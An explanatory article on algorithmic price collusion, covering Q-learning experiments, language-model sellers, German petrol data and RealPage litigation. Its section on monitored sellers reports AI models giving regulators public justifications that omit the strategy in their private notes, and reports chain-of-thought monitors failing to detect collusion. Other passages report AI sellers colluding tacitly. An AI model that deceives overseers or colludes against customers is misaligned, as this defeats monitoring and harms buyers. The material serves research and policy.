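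Retaliation can affect the price through the last term of the update. If the rival usually charges less after a price cut, the cut leads to states with low estimates. The estimate for cutting the price therefore falls, even though the cut was profitable on the day it was made. The rival's last price is part of the state, as the weather might be for a program that sold umbrellas, so the program doesn't need to represent the rival as a competitor with plans.

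A program can't learn about prices it never tries, so it sometimes picks one at random. Every choice is random at the start of a session, and the share of random choices then falls towards zero. While the rival is choosing at random, a price cut has no effect on the rival's next price. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) points out that a collusive strategy therefore can't be the best response at that stage. The programs can learn a collusive strategy only as the randomness fades.

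Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and fading speed, and ran 1,000 sessions for each. They treated learning as complete when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, or how far profits had moved from the one-round competitive level (0 percent) towards the monopoly level (100 percent). If firms earn 10 by competing and 15 by fully colluding, an average profit of 14.25 is a gain of 85 percent. The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across all the combinations, and 85 percent in the reference setting. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

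The programs coordinated in different ways. In the reference setting, both sellers ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent, the sellers held constant prices that differed from each other. In the rest, prices cycled, usually over two periods.

High profits alone don't show that the programs had learned to collude, because a program might charge too much only because it hasn't discovered that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore calculated the best possible reply to each program's final strategy. In 50.5 percent of sessions in the reference setting, both programs were playing the best reply to each other at the prices they actually charged (a Nash equilibrium). In the other sessions they came close. Across all sessions, the average program gave up about 0.2 percent of its possible profit, so even a very clever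 opponent would have had little to exploit. The programs were less reliable in situations they no longer encountered, and their strategies were very rarely the best reply in every situation.

If the high prices depend on retaliation, they should disappear when retaliation is impossible or doesn't matter. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, programs competed even less when they had no memory and so couldn't respond to a rival's move, which looked more like poor learning than collusion. In Calvano and colleagues' market, by contrast, programs without memory priced almost competitively. Giving future profits less weight also lowered the profit gain, from over 80 percent to 16 percent as that weight, δ, fell to 0.35. About 12 of those 16 points could come merely from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again, contrary to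 theory. Calvano and colleagues think this is because a lower δ also changes how quickly the programs overwrite what they have learned.

Other changes to the market reduced the gain without removing it:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| **Two equal sellers (reference setting)** | 85% |
| **Three sellers** | 64% |
| **Four sellers** | 56% |
| **One seller's costs a quarter of the other's** | 71% |
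| **Demand that varies at random** | 70% to 80% |
| **A seller that enters and leaves at random** | Under 60% |
| **100 possible prices instead of 15** | 70% |

The profit gain falls with more sellers partly because the algorithms have more to learn. With four sellers, each algorithm needs a table of more than 750,000 cells, and Calvano and colleagues did not make exploration fade more slowly to compensate. When they slowed it for three sellers, the profit gain rose to about 75 percent. Early laboratory experiments with people found that tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, though some later experiments found more of it.

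Random entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Fewer than one session in ten ended in equilibrium, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable share of cases. A market with random entry and exit is more realistic than the reference market, so the 85 percent figure probably overstates what the same programs would achieve in business.

### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled on their strategies, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. They chose the price that would earn that seller the most in that period. From the next period on, both programs followed the strategies they had learned.

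When one seller cut its price, the other did too. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, the second seller dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and the size of the first cut made little difference. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The first seller lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits on average, and its cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

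A short price war can be enough to deter undercutting when sellers are patient. With the petrol stations' profits and a δ of 0.95, a station that undercuts gains 5 but then loses about 9.3 over two days of ordinary competition. Permanent retaliation, which many theoretical models assume, never appeared in the simulations. Calvano and colleagues explain that random exploration would sooner or later have triggered it and kept both sellers at low prices.

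Calvano and colleagues read the drop and return in prices as punishment followed by forgiveness, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Another possible explanation is that prices simply drift back to a resting point after a disturbance. Calvano and colleagues counter that after small price cuts, both sellers went lower still before their prices recovered, which drift alone would not obviously explain. They also found that profit gains were higher where the rival's response was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76 across learning settings.

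### What the programs had to work with

The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody told them to collude. Each tried to maximize only its own profit and started with no knowledge of demand or of how the other program worked. Neither had a model to predict how the other would react to an untried price.

The programs had everything that the theory of tacit collusion requires. Each one saw its rival's last price immediately and without error, valued future profits almost as much as present ones, and faced the same rival for the whole session. The researchers chose all of these conditions. They also gave both sellers the same kind of program, which they suggest may make coordination easier.

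An investigator would find no deal between these pricing programs. Unlike with a human manager, though, the investigator could read a program's entire strategy from its table, including what it would do in situations that never came up.

### Sellers that take turns

Sellers in real markets seldom change their prices at the same moment, so Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices. Their products cost nothing to make and were identical, so the cheaper seller won every customer. Each program chose among seven prices based only on its rival's current price, so its table of learned values had just 49 cells, one for each pairing of a rival's price with its own.

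Klein ran the simulation 1,000 times, with 500,000 periods in each run. In 667 runs, the programs settled on strategies that were best replies to each other and earned more than competition would have. In 241 of those, they charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced one seller to undercut in these 241 runs, prices kept falling at first and that seller lost money overall. After a few periods, one of the programs jumped straight back to the monopoly price. The average price across runs rises gradually only because the jumps came at different times.

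With 25 prices instead of seven, the programs almost never reached an equilibrium, but average profits stayed above the competitive level. The programs undercut each other in small steps until one of them raised its price sharply and the decline began again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, and it resembles prices in some petrol markets. In each run, the same program made every jump and lost customers by doing so, while its rival profited from the higher prices that followed. The program that jumped could have earned more with a different strategy. Prices can therefore stay high without a stable arrangement that benefits both sellers, if one has learned a habit that benefits the other.

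Unlike Calvano and colleagues' programs, Klein's didn't need a record of past prices. Sellers took turns setting prices, so a program could tell from its rival's current price whether the rival had just undercut it. Giving each program its seller's own last price as well raised profits only moderately and slowed learning. Klein suggests that requiring sellers to change prices simultaneously would prevent this kind of collusion if the programs also couldn't respond to past prices. Short horizons also prevented collusion, as they had in Calvano and colleagues' market.

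### Faster learners and cruder ones

The main practical objection to these results is that learning takes so long. In the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average, which would be 97 years if prices changed every hour. But some collusion appears well before learning is complete. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, although Calvano and colleagues found that what a program learns with one rival is mostly specific to that rival.

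Frick tested a faster method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It uses neural networks instead of a table, so trying one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. It also learns to experiment more in situations where the best price is still unclear. The programs could set any price within a range and observed only market prices and their own profits. Some pairs learned to collude within 50,000 periods, which is still about six years if prices are set hourly.

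They did so less reliably than the Q-learning programs. The average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30 percent, and individual runs ranged from 10 to 60 percent. Sellers that chose their prices uniformly at random would have gained 40 percent, so the average alone is not evidence of coordination. Forced price cuts provide better evidence. They were unprofitable in 36 percent of Frick's tests, and when they were profitable, the seller typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

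The 36 percent figure is meaningful only if prices were also high, because a seller that already charges close to the competitive price has little to gain from another cut. When Frick ran the same test earlier in training, after 10,000 periods, prices were still close to competitive and the cuts were unprofitable in 41 percent of tests. Frick shows that prices were high in the successful runs, and that the rival responded to a cut by lowering its own price. The two sellers then matched each other's increases as prices rose again. With three sellers, the average gain fell to about 25 percent.

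Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, from a family of methods that developers use to fine-tune language models. It reached gains above 80 percent in only about 5,000 periods. But these programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut them without retaliation. The high prices lasted only because neither program had learned to take advantage of the other.

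Many firms use simpler software that estimates from past sales how customers respond to price and then calculates the most profitable price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that such software can raise prices above the competitive level without punishment or learned threats if its model of demand is wrong. One common error is to ignore competitors. Suppose two shops happen to raise their prices by 10 percent in the same week. Each loses few customers because the other's prices have risen too. A program that uses only its own shop's prices and sales will estimate that customers hardly respond to price, and will raise prices again.

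These cases need different remedies. If sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate against a price cut, making the sellers plan less far ahead or hiding rivals' prices may help. If a program has misjudged its customers because it ignores a rival, hiding the rival's prices will do nothing, and the firm needs a better estimate of demand. Someone who saw only the prices could not tell which remedy to use.

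### Electricity markets

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate such causes in a more complicated market. In each round, four generators bid to sell electricity over a small simulated grid, and the grid operator buys the cheapest combination of power that the lines can carry. The learning agents that choose the bids see the resulting prices across the grid but not one another's bids, so they can less easily tell who has undercut whom.

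Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the agents in 18 versions of this market, which differed in demand, in how unequal the generators' costs were, and in whether the power lines had limits. Prices were above the competitive level in many of them, and much further above it when the lines had limits. If the lines can't bring in enough cheap power from elsewhere, a generator can charge more without anyone's cooperation.

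They then examined three of the most suspicious cases by forcing one generator to bid for its own short-term profit. In two cases, both with low demand, rivals lowered their bids, reducing the first generator's profit, and later returned to their old bids. In one of these, only two of the three rivals retaliated. In the third case, which had higher demand, the rivals hardly responded and the generator kept its extra profit. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices there to the grid's limits.

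Retraining the agents with almost no memory or concern for the future eliminated the retaliation in both low-demand cases. But the bids did not fall consistently, so the grid limits were probably supporting high prices in those cases as well. A regulator who removed the agents' ability to retaliate might therefore see little change in the price of electricity.

These agents also learned less independently than Calvano and colleagues' programs. During training, the part of each agent that evaluated bids could use joint information about the market, although the agents did not communicate when they bid.

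## Whether the high prices rest on threats

When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou removed retaliation from their electricity market, some of the high bids remained. Even for Calvano and colleagues' much simpler market, economists disagree about whether retaliation keeps prices high.

Pricing programs might keep prices high for either of two reasons, and customers pay too much in both cases. Each program may have learned that a price cut starts a price war, which costs more than the cut earns. Or a program could earn more by undercutting its rival, but it stopped experimenting before it found out how. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious.

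### Programs that stop experimenting too soon

The clearest examples of spurious collusion come from markets where threats can't work. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied pricing programs that either had no memory of past prices or counted only current profit. A program without memory can't retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation doesn't deter a program that ignores future profit. The sellers offered identical products, so competition should have pushed prices down almost to cost, but they settled well above it.

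These programs updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged, so a program that tried a good price at a bad moment could underrate it for a long time. When Asker and colleagues had short-sighted programs calculate what every other price would have earned in the same period and update all their estimates at once, prices fell to the competitive level.

Calvano and colleagues put more of the blame on the programs' starting estimates. Asker and colleagues had set these far too high for every price, so each price a program tried earned less than expected, and the program moved on to another. The programs stopped experimenting once their estimates had fallen to realistic levels. But many of those estimates were out of date, because the rival had been changing its own prices throughout.

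To test this explanation, Calvano and colleagues simulated a similar market in which the product cost 1 to make and a monopolist would charge 2. Programs without memory ended up charging well above cost if they started with inflated estimates. If they experimented at random instead, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory that experimented at random also priced competitively when they gave future profits little weight, but earned over 80 percent of monopoly profits when they gave them a lot of weight.

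That is fairly strong evidence that the high prices rest on threats. If the programs were just bad at finding profitable prices, it is hard to see why they would fail only when they had a memory and took future profits into account.

Two programs can keep each other making mistakes without any threat. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows this with a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each ends up with $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends up with $1.80 and the other player with $3.80. Keeping the money is better whatever the other player does. Yet two Q-learning programs without memory invested most of the time when *g* was high.

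While both programs are investing, each occasionally keeps its money at random and earns $3.80, which raises its estimate for keeping until one program switches. The other then does badly by investing alone, so it switches too. Keeping now earns only $2, so the estimate for keeping falls quickly. The programs now rarely invest, so the estimate for investing hardly changes and still reflects the time when both invested. Investing soon looks better again, and both go back to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling".

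It happens only if the programs experiment too little. For two programs that start out alike, Banchio and Mantegazza calculate that both learn to keep their money if the share of periods in which they choose at random is at least

1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*)

This is two-thirds when *g* is 1.8 and about 18 percent when *g* is 1.2. Coupling also disappears if the programs update both estimates at the same speed.

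Coupling probably can't explain the original pricing result by itself. It doesn't need memory, but Calvano and colleagues' programs priced almost competitively without one.

### What a price war shows

The main evidence for threats in the original experiment was that when one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then recovered. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that non-collusive strategies can produce the same pattern. They studied a version of the market with only two prices, which made the strategies much easier to analyse, and found that a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria.

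One strategy that produces a price drop and recovery is "win-stay lose-shift", in which a seller keeps its price after a good result and changes it after a bad one. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning programs in a simple market learn this strategy. Suppose the two petrol stations in the earlier example follow it. One undercuts the other and earns 20 that day instead of 15. The other has a bad day, so it switches to the low price too, and both earn 10. Both then return to the high price. The station that undercut gained 5 and lost 5 a day later. At a discount factor of 0.95, that later loss is worth only 4.75, so undercutting was profitable despite the price war.

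Calvano and colleagues had also checked profits, and the price cuts they forced almost always lost money. But a seller that cheats doesn't have to go back to its old strategy after one period, and a longer plan might be profitable.

The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concedes that Q-learning algorithms can learn collusive equilibria, but only over periods too long to matter to a firm. It adds that the rivals in these experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. Firms might need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate those choices.

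In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) forced one pricing program to raise its price. A seller that raises its price sends customers to its rival, so a human cartel would have little reason to punish it. The programs responded with a price war anyway. Some also settled on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and punished moves away from them.

Calvano and colleagues reply that the collusion is still genuine, because some textbook strategies punish any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. They admit it is puzzling that programs would learn such a strategy by trial and error. The finding makes the programs look less like a human cartel, but it doesn't rule out deterrence, because a program that responds to every price change still responds to undercutting.

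### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined several of these tests in 2026. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs for two million periods in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched learning off and examined the strategies the programs had learned.

The original pattern reappeared. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level in 1,006, after about five periods on average. The cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still lowered its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and prices returned in the same way.

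With learning off, the last pair of prices determines the next, so each of the 225 possible price pairs can be traced to where it leads. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92 percent of their sessions and took this to mean that the programs could restart cooperation.

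For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested untrained programs by filling their tables with random numbers. Prices still returned after a forced change in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained programs, and the return took 14 periods instead of five. Training made recovery faster and more reliable, but recovery alone is weak evidence that a program is punishing anyone.

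The programs also did badly against an opponent that did punish undercutting. This opponent charged a high price until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price from then on. Of the 2,048 trained programs, 77 percent undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two proper punishment strategies by hand in tables the same size as the programs', and both worked, so the programs' tables were large enough to hold one.

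They then calculated each seller's most profitable plan against its frozen partner, allowing a new price in every period. On average, this plan raised a seller's discounted profits by 17.5 percent. Both sellers were already following their most profitable plans in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

This is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, where about half of the sessions ended in equilibrium and the average program earned only 0.2 percent less than it could have. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation considered only a single change from the prices the sellers were charging. A seller might gain nothing from one such change and still gain from a longer plan. If the earlier calculation did cover longer plans, the two results conflict. Differences in training explain only part of the gap, since the gain was still 10.4 percent in five pairs trained until their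 strategies were stable, as in the original experiment.

No pricing program would carry out such an exact calculation, but *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* suggests that one could still find the profitable plan in practice. In that study, a program that kept learning while its competitors' strategies stayed fixed found a way to exploit a collusive opponent, using a strategy more complicated than a single price cut.

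Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original programs miss these opportunities because they gradually stop experimenting. As random choices become rare, the two sellers keep visiting the same few combinations of prices, and most of the table still depends on its starting values or a few early trials. Prices stay high because neither seller tries the plan that would beat the other.

Some programs seem harder to exploit than this average suggests. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found no credible threats (threats that a seller would gain from carrying out) between trained pairs. But it also found Q-learning strategies to which the best reply was to keep cooperating.

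The audit also doesn't explain the best evidence for threats, which is that collusion weakens when programs give future profits less weight. It used only one discount factor, 0.95. Retaliation may matter most during training, when programs learn from price wars that simple price cuts are unprofitable. The experiments may then end before the programs discover a cleverer strategy. This explanation would fit most of the evidence on both sides, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may deter simple cuts. Their results apply only to table-based Q-learning, though, and programs that use neural networks may behave differently.

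### What happens when the partners change

If a program had learned a threat that works on any seller, it should keep prices high with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by pairing their trained programs with new partners. They turned off random experiments but let the programs keep learning. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, and they concluded that the coordination was "almost completely pair-specific."

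The gain then rose again, and the programs settled at a somewhat lower gain than before, in less than a tenth of their original training time. When Calvano and colleagues turned random experiments back on, collusion returned to its original level.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) studied a similar market with 20 possible prices. They switched off the programs' learning and paired them with new partners. The programs had reached profit gains of 70 to 87 percent with their original partners, but with new ones they priced competitively on average, however long they played. Once the programs could learn again, much of the collusion slowly returned.

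They call the problem overfitting, meaning that a program has learned details of its training that don't hold elsewhere. Two pairs of sellers could settle on the same high price and still respond very differently to other prices. When a seller from one pair met a seller from the other, neither responded in the way that had brought the original pairs back to the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 2,000 random matchings, also with learning off. Their collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The index measures how far the average *price* has moved from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1), whereas Calvano and colleagues' measure uses *profits*. The two can differ a lot, because profits rise quickly when prices first leave the competitive level and then level off near the monopoly price. The demand formula that both teams used gives a rough conversion,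 if we assume that both sellers charge the average price:

| Partners | Price index | Average price | Approximate profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 0.669 | 1.78 | 87% |
| **New, learning off** | 0.134 | 1.53 | 22% |

These profit gains are close to Calvano and colleagues' 85 and 20 percent, so collusion initially falls by about the same amount in both experiments. The later results differ because only programs that are still learning can rebuild collusion.

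Rematching doesn't always lower prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues also trained programs that could see only their own last price. In some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs, these programs learned to charge high prices and kept doing so with new partners. They couldn't have been retaliating, because they had no way to tell that a rival had undercut them. Each had learned a simple pricing rule that didn't depend on its partner. Hiding rivals' prices would prevent retaliation, but it could also produce high prices that persist when partners change.

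### Deterring and disturbing

A regulator who wants lower prices needs to know which of these explanations is right. If a seller charges a high price because it expects retaliation, the regulator can try to make undercutting more profitable, for instance by rewarding price cuts or penalising sellers that retaliate. The no-bribe condition follows the same logic, where the principal makes honesty more rewarding than silence.

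Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, apply a penalty of this kind during training. A program loses reward if it behaves differently after a rival's price cut than after cooperation. The method also nudges the programs towards competitive prices. Together, the two parts substantially reduced collusion in two kinds of market. Sivachandran and Paleja say they assume the programs use threats and have not established it. The reduction in collusion doesn't establish it either, because a habit that two programs share also depends on how each responds to the other's last price. The penalty would disrupt that habit even if the habit had never deterred a price cut.

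A penalty announced after training can't change the prices in a frozen table. If the firm trains the program further and subtracts the penalty from the profits it learns from, the program may learn to charge less. The managers who choose the program can still respond to a fine.

A regulator can break up a habit that exists only between two particular programs without changing what either program stands to gain. It could require one firm to replace its program, or encourage a new competitor to enter. Rotating auditors or AI monitors would break up a pairing in a similar way.

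If the programs keep learning, they can form the habit again, which took tens of thousands of periods in the rematching experiments. Forty thousand periods is about four and a half years if prices change every hour, but four weeks if they change every minute. So a single change of partner might be enough in a slow market, but a fast one would need repeated changes, each made before the new partners learn to keep prices high.

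## Language-model sellers, real markets and competition law

Changing partners interrupts collusion between Q-learning programs because each new pair needs thousands of periods to learn to collude again. Language models may not need that time because their training text already covers competition and price wars. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested how language models set prices without any practice.

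They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. In each of 300 periods, each seller's model saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own seller's sales and profits, before choosing a price. GPT-4 keeps no memory between requests, so the model also wrote down plans and insights, which were included in its next prompt. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or that the rival was also a computer program, and the sellers couldn't exchange messages.

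Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the model to explore many pricing strategies. The first also told it not to undermine profitability. The second added that it could try risky or aggressive options, and that charging less than a competitor typically increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

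The second version gave the model no new information, because models given the first version also answered, when asked, that undercutting usually sells more. A manager could write either version in good faith. The manager couldn't rely on the model's reassurance either, because GPT-4 answered that it would not lead a seller to collude.

### Fear of a price war

The models' written plans give some idea of why prices stayed high. Models given the first version mentioned price wars more often, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set prices again. Prices rose by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much, so the content of the notes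 mattered, not just their replacement.

It is less clear whether the sellers punished undercutting. With the first version, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the other's was only about 0.01 lower in the next. Calvano and colleagues' programs lowered their prices by about 0.24 after a forced cut. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that prices alone can't show whether a seller would respond to undercutting strongly enough to make it unprofitable. A language model may also keep its price high because it expects a price war that its rival would never start.

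Fish and colleagues found similar results when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when they used the much newer GPT-5.2. But the consultancy Keystone found no sustained collusion in longer runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose prices settled at the competitive level. So high prices may depend a good deal on the model and the set-up.

### Markets that mix models

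Competing firms may well use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case in a four-seller version of the same market. The sellers used the cheapest available versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to each model's minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each. The table gives the average profit gain, on Calvano and colleagues' scale, and the number of runs in which prices settled.

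| Models | Average profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude only** | 79% | 19 |
| **Gemini only** | 72% | 19 |
| **DeepSeek only** | 24% | 14 |
| **GPT only** | −15% | 0 |
| **Gemini and Claude** | 92% | 20 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek** | 73% | 14 |
| **Claude and DeepSeek** | 33% | 16 |
| **Gemini and GPT** | 35% | 1 |
| **Claude and GPT** | −4% | 3 |
| **GPT and DeepSeek** | −11% | 2 |
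| **One of each** | 2% | 5 |

GPT's negative figure came from prices that were too high even for the sellers' own profit, not from low prices. Its average price was 2.62, compared with a monopoly price of 2.05.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The average gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in unmixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude made more together than either did in unmixed markets, while the market with one of each model was nearly competitive. These individual comparisons are only suggestive, because none remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for making seven comparisons.

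The high prices in these markets don't seem to depend much on retaliation. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They lowered their prices over roughly the first 30 periods and then largely stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its price in the next period only 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. Prices stayed high mainly because the models started high and stopped adjusting early.

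Gemini kept prices up in mixed markets, but Claude earned more and DeepSeek more still, because they charged slightly less and took some of Gemini's customers. A law that punished whichever firm led prices upwards would therefore penalise one that gained less than some of its rivals.

Mixing different kinds of program may prevent collusion better than mixing brands of language model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) set language models against Q-learning programs and found no sustained collusion within 1,000 periods. It suggests this is because the Q-learning programs could not interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate. Adding sellers also lowered prices overall, though not steadily. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two language models, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

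### Sellers that know they are being watched

Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, added a simulated antitrust regulator to a market with two language-model sellers. The regulator either recorded what the sellers did without intervening, asked for a single revision, or vetoed prices.

No approach worked best for every model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while the request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level whatever the regulator did. The models' notes suggest that DeepSeek treated the regulator's price cap as a target to overshoot, while GPT treated it as a ceiling to stay just under. Claude described the lower price as its own discovery about the market.

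Each seller left three records of its reasoning: private notes, a public justification and a flag disclosing what it was doing. These often didn't match. In some cases the justification left out strategic thinking that was in the notes, which Anto and Vazquez call "cosmetic compliance". In others, even the notes didn't make the strategy clear. Across models, the flag was the most informative record, but none of the three reliably revealed how a model had understood the rule. An auditor who read only the public justifications could easily have missed the problem.

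*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which a small DeepSeek model set prices for both sellers over 300 periods. In some runs, the instructions included a warning that the government was monitoring the model's behaviour, its thoughts or both, to make sure it wasn't colluding. Each version had 20 runs. The competitive price was 1.47.

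| Warning | Average price | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.67 | 44% |
| **Behaviour monitored** | 1.62 | 28% |
| **Thoughts monitored** | 1.72 | 44% |
| **Both monitored** | 1.57 | 28% |

The paper calls the overall effect marginal. A fall from 44 to 28 percent would be useful, but each figure is uncertain by at least 14 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The warnings also didn't mention punishment. When another copy of the model fined the sellers, the profit gain was still 39 percent.

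Telling the model to avoid collusion cut the profit gain to 19 percent but raised the average price to 1.90, so customers and sellers were both worse off. The limits of a small model may explain this, since GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions.

The paper also tested whether a model's written reasoning would reveal collusion. The researchers could move the model's profit gain anywhere from 1 to 78 percent by altering its internal activity. Yet a second model that read the reasoning always estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent, and a panel of seven such judges did no better. The test was artificial because the researchers changed the behaviour from outside, and a model that colludes unprompted may show clearer signs of it.

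Written reasoning might not reveal collusion even when it is accurate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared the reasoning that pricing models wrote with what drove their prices. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best in markets with three sellers, but it still charged more than the competitive price. A regulator could read an accurate account of how each price was set and find no agreement in it.

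### German petrol stations

All of these markets were simulated, but there is some evidence from real ones. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Their main result, as Lee summarises it, is that in local markets with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did.

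Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so Assad and colleagues had to infer which ones did from prices. They looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in several ways at about the same time, including how often a station changed its prices, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if it showed enough of these breaks close together. This method will sometimes misclassify a station, for instance if a new manager began watching competitors more closely.

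The comparison between one adopter and two is the most informative part of the study. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station should have benefited even when its rival didn't have it. But a local change in demand, or some other factor, could have both led the two stations in a town to adopt the software and raised their margins. Assad and colleagues tried to rule this out by using adoption across each station's whole brand, which local conditions should influence much less.

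The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition in practice, but it can't show how. The programs may have learned to retaliate, or each may have ignored the other station and misestimated how customers respond to price, as in the earlier example of the two shops.

### When there is no agreement

In most countries, competition law would be hard to apply under either explanation. SCOCAblog's *The Limits of Competition Regulation in an AI Driven Market* explains that it is illegal for competitors to agree on prices, but generally lawful for each to keep its price high because it expects the others to do the same. Customers may pay the same price whether or not there is an agreement.

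Drawing the line there has practical advantages. A court can order managers to stop phoning each other about prices, but it can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore what the station across the road charges. Agreements also tend to leave evidence, such as e-mails or the testimony of a participant. If two language models arranged a price by e-mail, prosecutors could use the messages as evidence, but the sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment had only their prices and private notes.

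Firms can't necessarily avoid liability by blaming their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a prosecutor would still have to show that the firms agreed to something. Plaintiffs and lawmakers have therefore focused on what competitors share, above all data and software.

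The most prominent case concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022, alleging that the software enabled landlords to collude. The US government sued separately, alleging that RealPage's algorithm relied on competitively sensitive data. Shared data makes it easier to argue that landlords had an agreement, because a landlord who provides private figures, knowing that competitors do the same, has arguably joined a common plan.

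The court approved settlements of the renters' case in October 2026. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The court did not decide who was right, so the case does not establish how far existing law applies.

RealPage also settled with the federal government, on terms that the Justice Department announced in November 2025. Its software may no longer use competitors' current private data to set rents, and the company may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. These terms make it harder for landlords to coordinate through RealPage, but landlords can still watch one another's advertised rents.

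Other cases are still open. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states wants to continue its own lawsuit. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for RealPage and several landlords.

### Laws about shared software

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to any industry. It covers pricing software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data. Firms may not use such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and may not coerce others into following its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

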